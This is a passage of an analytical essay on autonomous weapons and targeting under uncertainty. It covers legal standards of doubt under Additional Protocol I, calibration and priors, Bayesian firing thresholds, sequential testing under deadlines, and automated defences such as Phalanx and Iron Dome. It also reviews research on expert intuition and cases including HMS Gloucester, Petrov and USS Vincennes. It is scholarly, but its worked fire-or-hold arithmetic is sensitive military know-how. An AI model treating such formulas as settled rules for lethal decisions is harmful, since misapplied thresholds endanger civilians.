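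Wounded fighters are harder still, because they may give no signal. Article 41 protects fighters whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, but a badly wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and see injuries that a helicopter crew cannot. The law judges each attacker on the information reasonably available at the time, so the same man's status may be clear to the infantry and ambiguous to the crew.

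The ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Machines would then not have to judge whether someone on foot is surrendering or directly participating in hostilities, but the tractor with steel plates would still be hard to classify.

### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) similarly requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that buildings such as homes, schools and places of worship are not being used for military action.

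Neither article states how much doubt is enough. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the states that drafted the treaty rejected two attempts to be more specific. Australia wanted the presumption to last until the person's status had been established in some other way. Belgium and Britain wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act.

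States have since adopted different standards, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares several. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Under the ICRC's commentary, which is stricter, attackers should seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Many lawyers consider this unrealistic because there is nearly always some doubt in war.

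The United States is not a party to the treaty, and the Pentagon's law of war manual used to reject the presumption. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes one reason, that fighters might exploit the presumption by hiding among civilians. Since 2023 the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In the Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a military lawyer objected that lawyers now had to advise commanders to apply a presumption without being able to say how much certainty would overcome it.

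A numerical threshold would address that complaint. Vestner thinks AI will lead states to adopt one, because engineers have to turn legal standards into settings. Armed forces might decide, for instance, that 80 per cent certainty counts as the absence of doubt. He accepts that the figure could vary with the target and the situation, but argues that it could never be below 50 per cent.

Schmitt and Schauss reject a fixed threshold of uncertainty and argue that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. Under their test, an attack is lawful if the value of its intended effect times the probability of achieving it is greater than the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it. The probability of the intended effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon destroys it, and whether destroying it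 brings the military result. The probability of unintended harm depends on whether the attacker has misidentified the target and whether the weapon destroys it.

If the weapon is equally likely to destroy either kind of target, and destroying the right one is certain to bring the result, the comparison reduces to the threshold *F*/(*F* + *H*) for the aircraft over the strait. If the target is valuable enough, that threshold falls below Vestner's minimum of 50 per cent. Schmitt and Schauss warn against calculating with their formula because people cannot measure its values. Sari also thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold.

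Both Vestner's threshold and this formula use a single probability that the target is lawful, but when the evidence is ambiguous, the attacker has only a range of probabilities. The legal scholar Adil Haque's proposal, which Schmitt and Schauss describe but do not adopt, comes closer to dealing with this. Haque requires the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the contrary evidence, and to be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. A single anonymous tip, with no evidence against it, might meet the first condition and fail the second. A state could express both conditions numerically by setting a minimum probability and limiting the width of the range.

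A numerical threshold for doubt would not settle which kinds of doubt trigger the presumption of civilian status. Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan describe this dispute in the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025). The ICRC's guidance applies the presumption to doubt about what a civilian is doing as well as to doubt about who is a civilian. Michael Schmitt has argued that if it is unclear whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation, the attacker could presume that it does, because the civilian chose to create the doubt. Nils Melzer, defending the ICRC's position, replied that the doubt may come from something as ordinary as approaching a checkpoint. If it is unclear what the man digging by the road is doing, the ICRC's position would have the attacker presume that he is not directly participating, while Schmitt's would allow the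 attacker to presume that he is.

Trumbull argues that the law has never required certainty, only reasonable judgements made in good faith on the available information, and that uncertainty alone does not make an autonomous weapon unlawful. Whether its use is lawful depends on what the weapon can do and on how and where the operator uses it. This is probably the best reading of current law, but Trumbull does not propose a number that engineers could program.

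### Reporting doubt and holding fire

An engineer might answer Cummings by building a calibrated system, meaning one whose stated probabilities match the results. Of all the vehicles it rates as 80 per cent likely to be armoured, 80 per cent are. Such a system could report how uncertain each classification is and hold fire whenever its confidence was too low.

This works for noise because testers can show the system thousands of vehicles whose type they know, measure its errors and correct its confidence estimates. Commanders can then choose how many tanks they are willing to miss to spare a bus.

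A confidence threshold only partly works with ambiguity. Suppose engineers calibrate Trumbull's drone in an area where half the vehicles are armoured. When it identifies a vehicle as armoured, it correctly reports a 91 per cent probability. If the army then moves it to an area where one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, the true probability is 9 per cent, but the drone still reports 91 because nothing in the image has changed. To avoid this error, someone who knows the area has to supply a realistic range for the share of armoured vehicles. The drone can then use it to calculate a range of probabilities for each identification, and hold fire whenever the lower end is below the threshold.

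Holding fire can also be dangerous. Little is usually lost when a drone lets a vehicle go because its identity is in doubt, but a ship that waits may be sunk. An enemy who learned that a system held fire in cases of doubt would also have good reason to create doubt. The Pentagon once feared that fighters would exploit the presumption of civilian status in this way. Human officers who hold fire when in doubt face the same problem.

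When a category is vague, testers have no correct answers to check the system against. If lawyers disagree about the cook, nobody can label his picture "lawful" or "unlawful" without taking a side. Engineers could train the system on lawyers' votes, and it might estimate that 60 per cent of them would approve an attack. That figure would measure disagreement among lawyers, and no further fact about the cook would show which of them were right. Commanders could still tell the system to hold fire wherever lawyers disagree. That policy is workable, but by adopting it the commanders themselves decide how to treat the borderline cases.

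The proposal is weakest on novel cases, because calibration describes how a system did on cases like those in its tests. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) point out in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a learning system gives the most likely answer based on its training data, and that its mistakes can look senseless to people. Engineers can add a detector that makes the system hold fire when an image is unlike anything in training. The detector might catch the farmer's tractor if the plates gave it a strange shape, but would miss it if they made it look like an ordinary armoured vehicle.

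## What time pressure does to a decision

A deadline limits how much evidence can arrive before someone has to choose. It can make holding fire the right decision even when an aircraft is very probably hostile.

### How much evidence is enough

Suppose an aircraft appears from behind a headland and will be able to fire at a warship in twenty seconds. Based on earlier traffic, an estimated 2 per cent of aircraft on this course are hostile. This estimate is called the prior, the probability assigned before anyone examines this particular aircraft. The ship's sensor flags 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Each look takes ten seconds, and an error in one look doesn't make an error in the next more likely.

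The firing threshold is still *F*/(*F* + *H*), where *F* is the harm of shooting down a harmless aircraft and *H* is the harm of letting a hostile one through. Equivalently, the odds that the aircraft is hostile, *p*/(1 − *p*), must be greater than *F*/*H*. Suppose *F* is nine times *H*, because the aircraft may be full of passengers and the ship has other defences that would probably stop a missile. The threshold is then 90 per cent, or odds of nine to one.

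A hostile aircraft is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the sensor (0.95/0.05), so each positive look multiplies the odds that it is hostile by 19. The odds start at 1 to 49. They rise to 19 to 49 after one positive look (a probability of about 28 per cent), 361 to 49 after two (about 88 per cent) and 6,859 to 49 after three (about 99 per cent).

In twenty seconds, the captain has time for only two looks. Even if both are positive, the probability is 88 per cent, just short of the threshold. Firing would then do an expected harm of 1.08*H*, against 0.88*H* for holding fire. The least harmful policy is therefore to let every aircraft on this course through. With thirty seconds, the captain could fire after three positive looks. This would cut the expected harm by about 80 per cent, averaged over all the aircraft on the course.

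Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, reports a similar result for several sensors combined. Ralston imagined a defence that used an IFF query, a system that recognises aircraft types, a human lookout and reports from a data network. He assumed that nine in ten aircraft were friendly. Given the weight he gave each kind of error, the combined readings had to multiply the odds that an aircraft was hostile by at least 81 before the defence could call it hostile. Only about 13 per cent of hostile aircraft and fewer than one in a thousand friendly aircraft produced readings that strong.

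Ralston then raised the friendly share to 99 per cent, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. To justify firing, the readings now had to multiply the odds that a target was hostile by 891. The strongest combination of sensor readings multiplied them by only 270, so the best rule was never to fire. An unanswered IFF query contributed a factor of only 2.25, which makes it weak evidence. Ralston made up the sensors' error rates, so his results illustrate the method and do not describe any real defence.

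He also showed that a short deadline can be met by collecting independent observations from several sensors at once. When he added three more imperfect sensors, the share of friendly aircraft wrongly called hostile fell from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, with half of the hostile aircraft correctly identified in both cases. This works only if the sensors' errors are unrelated.

Doctors have a similar threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) re-examines Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is greater than the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. Few clinicians use the model, partly because its thresholds look implausible compared with what doctors do. One possible reason is that people weigh harms and benefits differently.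 Commanders have the same difficulty, and Ralston expected that they would have to decide largely by judgement how bad each kind of error would be.

### When nobody knows the prior

The 2 per cent prior in the example came from a record of earlier traffic. At the start of a war there may be no such record, and the evidence is then ambiguous, as defined earlier. Suppose the captain can only say that the prior is between 0.5 and 10 per cent.

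| Positive looks in a row | Time taken | Prior of 0.5% | Prior of 2% | Prior of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 9% | 28% | 68% |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 64% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

After two positive looks, the probability that the aircraft is hostile lies between 64 and 98 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold falls inside that range, so the calculation no longer settles whether to fire. The decision depends on whether the prior, the probability that the aircraft was hostile before any looks, is above about 2.4 per cent. A captain should hold fire with a prior of one in fifty and shoot with a prior of one in forty, but no crew in a new war could tell those two rates apart.

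A third positive look would lift the whole range above the threshold, and the captain could fire without knowing the prior any better. More time can therefore make up for ambiguity, as long as it brings more independent evidence. A short deadline combined with ambiguous evidence, which is the situation Cummings worries about, is much worse than either alone.

Time pressure is equally bad for an officer and a computer, unless one has information the other lacks. Ralston left uncertain priors for further research.

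### Why a faster processor may not help

Suppose that each ten-second look consists of nine seconds waiting for the radar antenna to come round again and one second of computing. A processor a thousand times faster would shorten each look to just over nine seconds, so the third look would still arrive too late, after about 27 seconds. If computing took four of the ten seconds, the same processor would shorten each look to about six seconds, and the captain would have three looks within the deadline.

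A computer can run the same image through its classifier a million times in a second, but this adds no information because the image and its flaws are the same each time.

Better software may get more information from each look. If the sensor flagged 95.5 per cent of hostile aircraft and 4.5 per cent of the others, two positive looks would raise the probability that the aircraft is hostile to a little over 90 per cent, and the captain could fire. The thousandfold increase in speed did not make that possible. Such a small improvement in accuracy is enough here only because the earlier figure of 88 per cent was already close to the threshold.

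Earlier detection also gives the crew more time. The aircraft over the strait flies at 200 metres a second, so a radar plane that detected it 60 kilometres further out would add five minutes.

### When to stop looking

When there is no time for another look, the threshold *F*/(*F* + *H*) determines whether the captain should fire. Before that, the captain can also wait. Psychologists call the choice between acting now and gathering more evidence a stopping problem. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* traces the first attempt to solve it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

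*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) proposed a test that does not fix the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the observer updates the ratio of how likely the evidence so far would be under the hypothesis "hostile" to how likely it would be under "harmless". The observer accepts "hostile" if the ratio rises above an upper boundary, accepts "harmless" if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise makes another observation.

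The boundaries depend on how many errors the observer will tolerate. Let *α* be the tolerated share of harmless aircraft judged hostile, and *β* the tolerated share of hostile aircraft missed. The upper boundary is roughly (1 − *β*)/*α* and the lower one *β*/(1 − *α*). With *α* at 0.1 per cent and *β* at 10 per cent, the boundaries are about 900 and 0.1. On the warship, a positive look multiplies the ratio by 19 and a negative look divides it by 19. The crew would therefore call an aircraft hostile once positive looks outnumber negative ones by three, and dismiss it once negative looks lead by one.

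The sequential test greatly reduces the number of looks a crew needs. A harmless aircraft takes 1.1 looks on average, because the first look usually clears it, and a hostile one takes 3.1. A crew that always took three looks, and called an aircraft hostile only if all three were positive, would miss 14 per cent of hostile aircraft, compared with about 5 per cent for the sequential test. The sequential test wrongly classifies about one harmless aircraft in 7,200 as hostile, compared with one in 8,000 under the three-look rule.

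Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among tests with error rates no higher than its own, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof applies to a choice between two exactly specified hypotheses. Deciding whether an aircraft is a bomber, an airliner, a smuggler or a lost student pilot does not fit that description well.

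Some searches are also long, even though the average is low. If a hostile aircraft gives two positive looks and then a negative one, the crew needs at least two more positive looks, for a total of at least fifty seconds. A deadline cuts off the hardest cases first because they take longest. Ralston found a related problem when he limited his imaginary defence to making each kind of error at most 1 per cent of the time. With mediocre sensors, it often gave no identification.

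In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu worked out how the best rule changes when time is limited. The two boundaries are fixed when there is no deadline, but a deadline makes them move towards each other over time until they meet and the observer has to choose. The result also holds when the observer knows only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment, like a captain unsure of the range of the enemy's missiles.

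In their model, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the boundaries meet at a probability of one half. If *F* is nine times *H*, they meet at 90 per cent instead. A captain who is 92 per cent sure and has time for one more look should still wait, even though the probability is above the threshold. Firing at once would do an expected harm of 0.72*H*. Looking again, and firing only if the result is positive, would reduce that to about 0.08*H*, provided the extra look does no harm itself. As the deadline approaches, the probability needed to justify firing falls to the threshold, but never below it.

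Frazier and Yu assume that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least as large as the loss an observer should expect from guessing. This assumption doesn't quite fit weapons release, because letting the time run out amounts to holding fire or, if the person has only a veto, to firing.

### Where automatic defences work well

Some threats arrive too fast for people to play any part in the response, and armed forces have used automatic defences against them for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on warships, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. Israel's Iron Dome launches interceptors at rockets. In *Technology and Society*, Cummings writes that these systems have the authority to launch because people need half a second to react even when they are paying perfect attention.

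Suppose a missile is skimming the sea towards a ship at 300 metres a second, and the ship's gun can hit it once it is within 1,500 metres. The crew then has five seconds to shoot it down. The missile travels 150 metres in half a second, so nobody could aim the gun by hand. A person could still press a button to approve firing in that time, but only if they had already decided to. Identifying the object takes much longer than half a second, and a second missile may be close behind the first.

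Speed alone would not make it safe to leave the decision to a machine, but it helps that hardly anything harmless behaves like the target. Airliners, for example, do not fly at warships a few metres above the waves. Suppose that half of all objects with this height, speed and course are missiles, and that losing the ship would be nine times as bad as destroying something harmless. The threshold for firing is then 10 per cent and the probability of a missile is already 50 per cent, so the gun should fire without waiting for another sensor reading. Even with the 90 per cent threshold from the earlier example, one positive reading from the same sensor would raise the probability to 95 per cent, which is enough to justify firing.

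A rocket is easier still. Once its motor burns out, it follows a predictable arc, and a computer can work out where it will land. Iron Dome uses this to ignore rockets heading for open ground. Intercepting one by mistake mostly wastes an interceptor, so *F* is small. There are only a few kinds of possible object, and engineers can describe them in advance with fixed rules.

Yuval Steinitz, chairman of Rafael, the state-owned company that makes Iron Dome, said in May 2026 that Hamas and Hezbollah had fired some 40,000 rockets at Israel since October 2023 (Reuters, *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says*). He put the success rate at "around 98%, even 99%". He also said that Iran had fired about 1,500 ballistic missiles since 2024 and that only several dozen had got through, which would be a few per cent.

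These are a manufacturer's figures, and Steinitz did not say whether the success rate covered every rocket or only those that Iron Dome tried to stop. Cummings noted in 2019 that the accuracy of both Iron Dome and the American Patriot system was disputed. The figures also measure only how often a hostile rocket gets past the defence. Cummings's argument depends on how often a machine would attack something harmless, such as a passing airliner, and a system that stops 99 per cent of rockets could still make that mistake.

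That second error becomes more important as the range of targets grows. *Iron Dome's next leap* (Bihler, June 2026) reported that Rafael and Israel's Defence Ministry had tested an upgraded Iron Dome against rockets, cruise missiles and drones. A rocket's path identifies it, but drones and cruise missiles can turn, and a hostile drone may look much like a friendly one or a light aircraft. The ministry and Rafael described the tests as proof of new capabilities. Success against those targets would be further evidence that the system can hit what it is aimed at, but would not show how well it distinguishes them from harmless aircraft.

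Nearby friendly aircraft change the problem in a similar way. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) notes that the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Using the same automatic gun may be safe in an empty sea but reckless beside an airport, because both the prior and *F* differ.

### Deadlines that commanders choose

Some time pressure comes from the situation itself, as when a ship's crew has to respond to a missile before it hits. In other cases, the people in charge create the pressure by deciding how quickly the work should go. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the first kind inherent scarcity of time and the second induced scarcity.

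Their example of a decision where time is inherently scarce is nuclear early warning. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will give leaders more time to think by detecting launches faster, as some planners hope. A system with an excellent average record may still be wrong about a particular launch, it may make mistakes no person would make, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. Someone therefore has to check the warning, which could use up the time the system saved.

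AI leaves leaders less time to decide only if the extra checking it requires takes longer than the time it gains. If AI raises the alarm five minutes earlier but its output takes seven minutes longer to check than an older system's, leaders lose two minutes. Only the extra checking counts because leaders would have to check a warning from an older system too, as a Soviet false alarm in 1983 showed. Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements of the time gained or the extra checking, so their argument shows that the gain is uncertain but doesn't rule it out. A separate sensor that could confirm or contradict the warning would save much of the checking.

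The example of induced scarcity comes from reports about Israel's targeting in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* reported, citing anonymous military sources, that the army used AI systems to propose people and buildings to bomb. One source said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Sources also described a factory-like pace and said their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

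If these accounts are accurate, the chain of command set the short time for each decision. An analyst could have taken an hour without anyone on the Israeli side being hit by a missile as a result. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice described breached the duty to take precautions in attack.

Checking that a target is male does little to confirm that the system identified him correctly. According to the reports, about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. If everyone it marked correctly was a man, and so were 95 per cent of the people it marked wrongly, confirming that a target is male would raise the probability of a correct identification only from 90 to 90.5 per cent. A check that took just as long but used unrelated evidence, such as a recent report of where the person worked, could raise it far more.

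Time pressure from a chosen workload is also easier to relieve than pressure from an incoming missile, which extra staff cannot delay. An analyst who has to review 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, but ten analysts sharing the work would have 48 minutes for each.

Some cases lie between the two. A commander may set a fast pace because fighters move every night and yesterday's information will be useless tomorrow. The threat sets part of the deadline, but the commander still chooses whether to attack on thin evidence or let some targets go. The captain in the strait also depends on earlier choices, such as whether the navy sent a radar plane with the ship.

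### Whether faster machines shorten everyone's deadlines

Many writers on military AI expect a race in which each side speeds up because the other might. In an article for CNAS, an American think tank, Paul Scharre argues that autonomy will allow large swarms of drones that change faster than people can respond. He expects defenders to then use more autonomy themselves, until people can no longer supervise their machines and have to trust them. Amoroso and colleagues also think fear of falling behind is already shaping the plans of the leading military powers.

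Both are arguments about incentives, and neither includes measurements of how decision times have changed. The incentives are real where the side that fires first gains a large advantage. Even if two armies would both be safer with slow, careful checks, each may drop them for fear that the other will do so first.

The captain over the strait has seven and a half minutes because of the aircraft's speed, the range at which the radar found it and the range of its missiles. Better software could help an enemy plan the attack more quickly, but it would not change any of these or make a missile fly faster.

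More targets can leave less time for each decision even when speeds stay the same. If 40 drones approached instead of one aircraft, and the crew had to judge them one at a time, the same seven and a half minutes would allow about eleven seconds for each, enough for a single ten-second look. This supports Scharre's point about swarms, although the pressure comes from the number of decisions. A swarm also changes the prior, since 40 drones flying together towards a warship are much less likely to be harmless than one silent aircraft. The crew may be able to judge the group as a whole.

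Faster machines can also give people more time. If software cut the time needed to assemble a track from three minutes to ten seconds, the captain would have almost three more minutes to consider the track. Commanders could give that time to the captain or use it to handle more targets.

Even the nuclear deadline is partly a choice. A government has to decide before impact only if it plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive. If it has enough weapons on submarines that would survive the attack, it can wait to see whether the warning was true.

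## Expert human judgement and when it can be trusted

Cummings ranks expertise highest because she thinks experienced officers have knowledge that a computer lacks. Psychologists have studied what experts know and how they use it, and two who began as opponents have agreed on when to trust expert judgement.

### Recognising the situation

Much of the case for expert intuition comes from studies of firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders for the US Army. The commanders had 23 years' experience on average, and each described a difficult, non-routine fire. The interviewers identified 156 moments in these accounts when the commander could have acted differently. Fewer than 12 per cent of these moments showed any sign that the commander had compared two or more options. In over 80 per cent, the commander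 had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what usually works in it.

Klein's team built these findings into the recognition-primed decision model, which runs as follows:

1. The commander notices cues and recognises the situation as a type they know.
2. Recognition brings four things to mind, which Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, lists as expectations, plausible goals, relevant cues and typical actions.
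3. The commander imagines carrying out the typical action in this particular place.
4. If it would work, they do it. If it has a flaw, they change it, and if they can't fix it, they imagine the next most plausible action.

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* points out that the commander may also reassess the situation. An officer who thinks the aircraft over the strait is a late airliner will expect it to hold its course and height. If it dives towards the ship, the officer has reason to think again.

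The method is fast because the commander accepts the first option that works rather than looking for the best one. But the evidence for it has limits. The firefighters were describing fires from memory, mostly from the past year. They rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer many of the decision points. The interviews show how experienced people decide but don't measure how often they are right.

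Warship crews appear to work in much the same way. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* reports interviews with 31 experienced users of Aegis, the US Navy system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. They described 14 real incidents involving 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was happening. The crews made all 103 by matching features to situations they knew or by building a story that explained the evidence. They found 95 per cent of their courses of action by recognition.

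### Three questions in a fixed order

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explains fast decisions as the use of "fast and frugal" rules. Someone following such a rule checks a few cues in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles the decision.

His best-known example comes from a Michigan hospital where doctors were sending about nine in ten patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, though most did not need it. In 1997 two medical researchers, Lee Green and David Mehr, proposed a rule with three questions. The first is whether the electrocardiogram shows a particular change in what doctors call the ST segment. If it does, the patient goes to coronary care. If it doesn't, the second question is whether chest pain is the main complaint. If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If it is, the third question is whether the patient has at least one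 of a short list of other signs, such as an earlier heart attack. Patients who do go to coronary care, and the others go to an ordinary bed.

Under the rule, a patient whose electrocardiogram shows the change goes straight to coronary care, whatever the answers to the other questions would have been. A patient without the change who has chest pain and a previous heart attack also goes there, but only after the third question. On the hospital's data, the rule caught more of the heart attacks than the doctors had and sent fewer healthy patients to the unit, although the sample had fewer than a hundred patients.

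Gigerenzer argues that ignoring information can make a decision more accurate as well as faster. A formula that weighs fifty cues needs many past cases to get the weights right. With only a few cases, it fits chance patterns that won't recur.

An officer could use a similar rule for aircraft over the strait. The officer would first check whether the aircraft gives a valid friendly reply, then whether it is flying steadily along a civil route, and would hold fire if either is true. If neither is, the officer would fire only if the aircraft had dived towards the ship or switched on a targeting radar. The silent aircraft is on course for a civil airport, so the officer would hold fire after the second check. The officer would also hold fire on a bomber whose pilot knew the rule and flew along the route.

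Gigerenzer's theory is a problem for Cummings, because a computer can perfectly follow a rule made up of three questions. If experts decide this way, their contribution is choosing the rule and noticing when it doesn't fit. Klein's model leaves people more to do, since the commander also has to imagine how an action would turn out.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Klein spent his studying experts who got things right. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed. Both accepted that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned, even if the expert can't name the cue.

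They concluded that intuition of this kind is skilled only if two conditions hold. First, the cues an expert can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, which they call high validity. Second, the expert must have had a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, and researchers later worked out which signs the nurses had been using. Stock pickers fail the first condition because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

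High validity does not require certainty. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples of uncertain activities in which skill still helps, because the best moves reliably improve the odds.

Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century doctor accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

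An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People tend to feel sure when the evidence fits together, even if it is flimsy and several pieces repeat the same information. Skill in one task may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise in photo interpreters but poor performance in intelligence analysts. That matters for targeting, where one person may recognise a lorry in an image and another has to say what it is for.

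Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Kahneman and Klein also looked at when simple formulas beat people. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. They argue that formulas do better when cues are weak, because formulas use cues consistently, and when cues are so strong that people fail only through lapses of attention. The automatic missile defences described earlier are an example of the second case. But building a formula requires a set of similar past cases, a reliable way to tell what the right answers were, and conditions that will not soon change. Both engineers and officers would have little of this to work with in an ambiguous attack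 at the start of a war.

### Whether weapons release meets the conditions

Some of the cues are valid. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and treat one below 10,000 feet as more of one. Many aircraft fly in between, where height is of little help in judging the threat. Speed, course and radar signals are ambiguous in the same way. A low aircraft may slow down to aim or for other reasons. Officers would ideally use about twelve such variables, and two or three are rarely enough to determine whether an aircraft is a threat.

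Crews rarely get to practise on real attacks. The official British despatch on the 1991 Gulf War, published in The Gazette, records that aircraft attempted only one attack in the direction of the naval force. Suppose one unidentified approach in a thousand is an attack, and a crew deals with 500 approaches during a deployment. The crew would have a 39 per cent chance of meeting even one attack. Most crews would get all their experience from harmless aircraft.

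False alarms can teach operators to dismiss warnings. In the Falklands War of 1982, an Argentine missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield only a few minutes after another ship first detected the attack. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1986), spurious radar contacts on previous days had left some doubt about whether the new ones were real. Sheffield had not picked up the warning signals itself because its satellite transmitter was interfering with its receiver, and by the time its crew recognised the threat, it was too late to respond.

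How much an officer learns afterwards depends on the decision. If a ship holds fire and the aircraft lands at a civil airport, the officer learns what it was within minutes. If a drone kills a man carrying a rifle, nobody may ever find out who he was. An army that counted everyone it killed as a fighter unless someone proved otherwise would record almost every strike as a success, much as the typhoid doctor saw his predictions come true.

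Exercises let people practise decisions for which the right answer is known. However, *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025), an article on military education, notes that the time and effort exercises require limit how often anyone can practise. It recommends adding short written scenarios, which are quicker and easier to run. Both exercises and written scenarios include only the attacks that their designers thought of.

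So crews can probably become expert at recognising normal traffic and carrying out procedures. There is much less reason to expect them to become expert at spotting a rare attack that looks like normal traffic, which is the case Cummings's argument depends on.

### HMS Gloucester and Stanislav Petrov

Early on 25 February 1991, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was off Kuwait with an American battleship nearby. According to The Gazette, Gloucester's radar detected a fast-moving contact leaving the coast 21 miles away. In less than a minute, the operations room assessed it as a Silkworm anti-ship missile and fired two missiles that destroyed it. Commander John Tighe told reporters at the time that the ship had fired less than 50 seconds after detection, according to an Associated Press report quoted by the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

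The despatch does not explain how the crew knew. Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) gives the account of Michael Riley, who was in charge of air defence. American A-6 attack jets had been coming back from raids along the same path, some with their transponders off, and on the screen the new contact looked much like one of them. Riley felt sure within seconds that it was a missile but couldn't explain why. He waited for a height reading, which took most of the time he had. The reading put the contact at about 1,000 feet, well below the jets' usual height, and he gave the order to fire.

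Riley believed he saw the contact accelerate, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein suggested that because the missile was flying so low, the radar first picked it up further from the shore than it usually picked up a jet, which would have made the missile seem to come off the coast unusually fast. If he is right, Riley responded to a valid cue but misdescribed it, as we would expect from the nurses' experience.

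On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The system signalled that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. Soviet leaders would have needed most of the missiles' flight time to decide on a response, so Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. Investigators later blamed the warning on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

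Petrov described his reasoning in interviews from the 1990s onwards. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later called his judgement a 50-50 guess.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose a fault would show five or fewer missiles nine times in ten, while a real first strike would show so few only once in a hundred. Seeing five or fewer would then divide the odds of a real attack by 90, so a probability of 50 per cent would fall to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but the argument depends only on the large difference between the two rates.

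### USS Vincennes and the Black Hawks

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and Iranian military jets used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats. His crew told him that the aircraft had given a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, was descending towards the ship, and had not answered repeated radio warnings.

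The ship's recordings contradicted the first two reports. The airliner had been sending a civil code and climbing steadily inside a civil air route. The operator had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The airliner had indeed not answered the warnings, but this was weak evidence, because a crew busy with the climb and air traffic control might not have realised that the warnings were meant for them.

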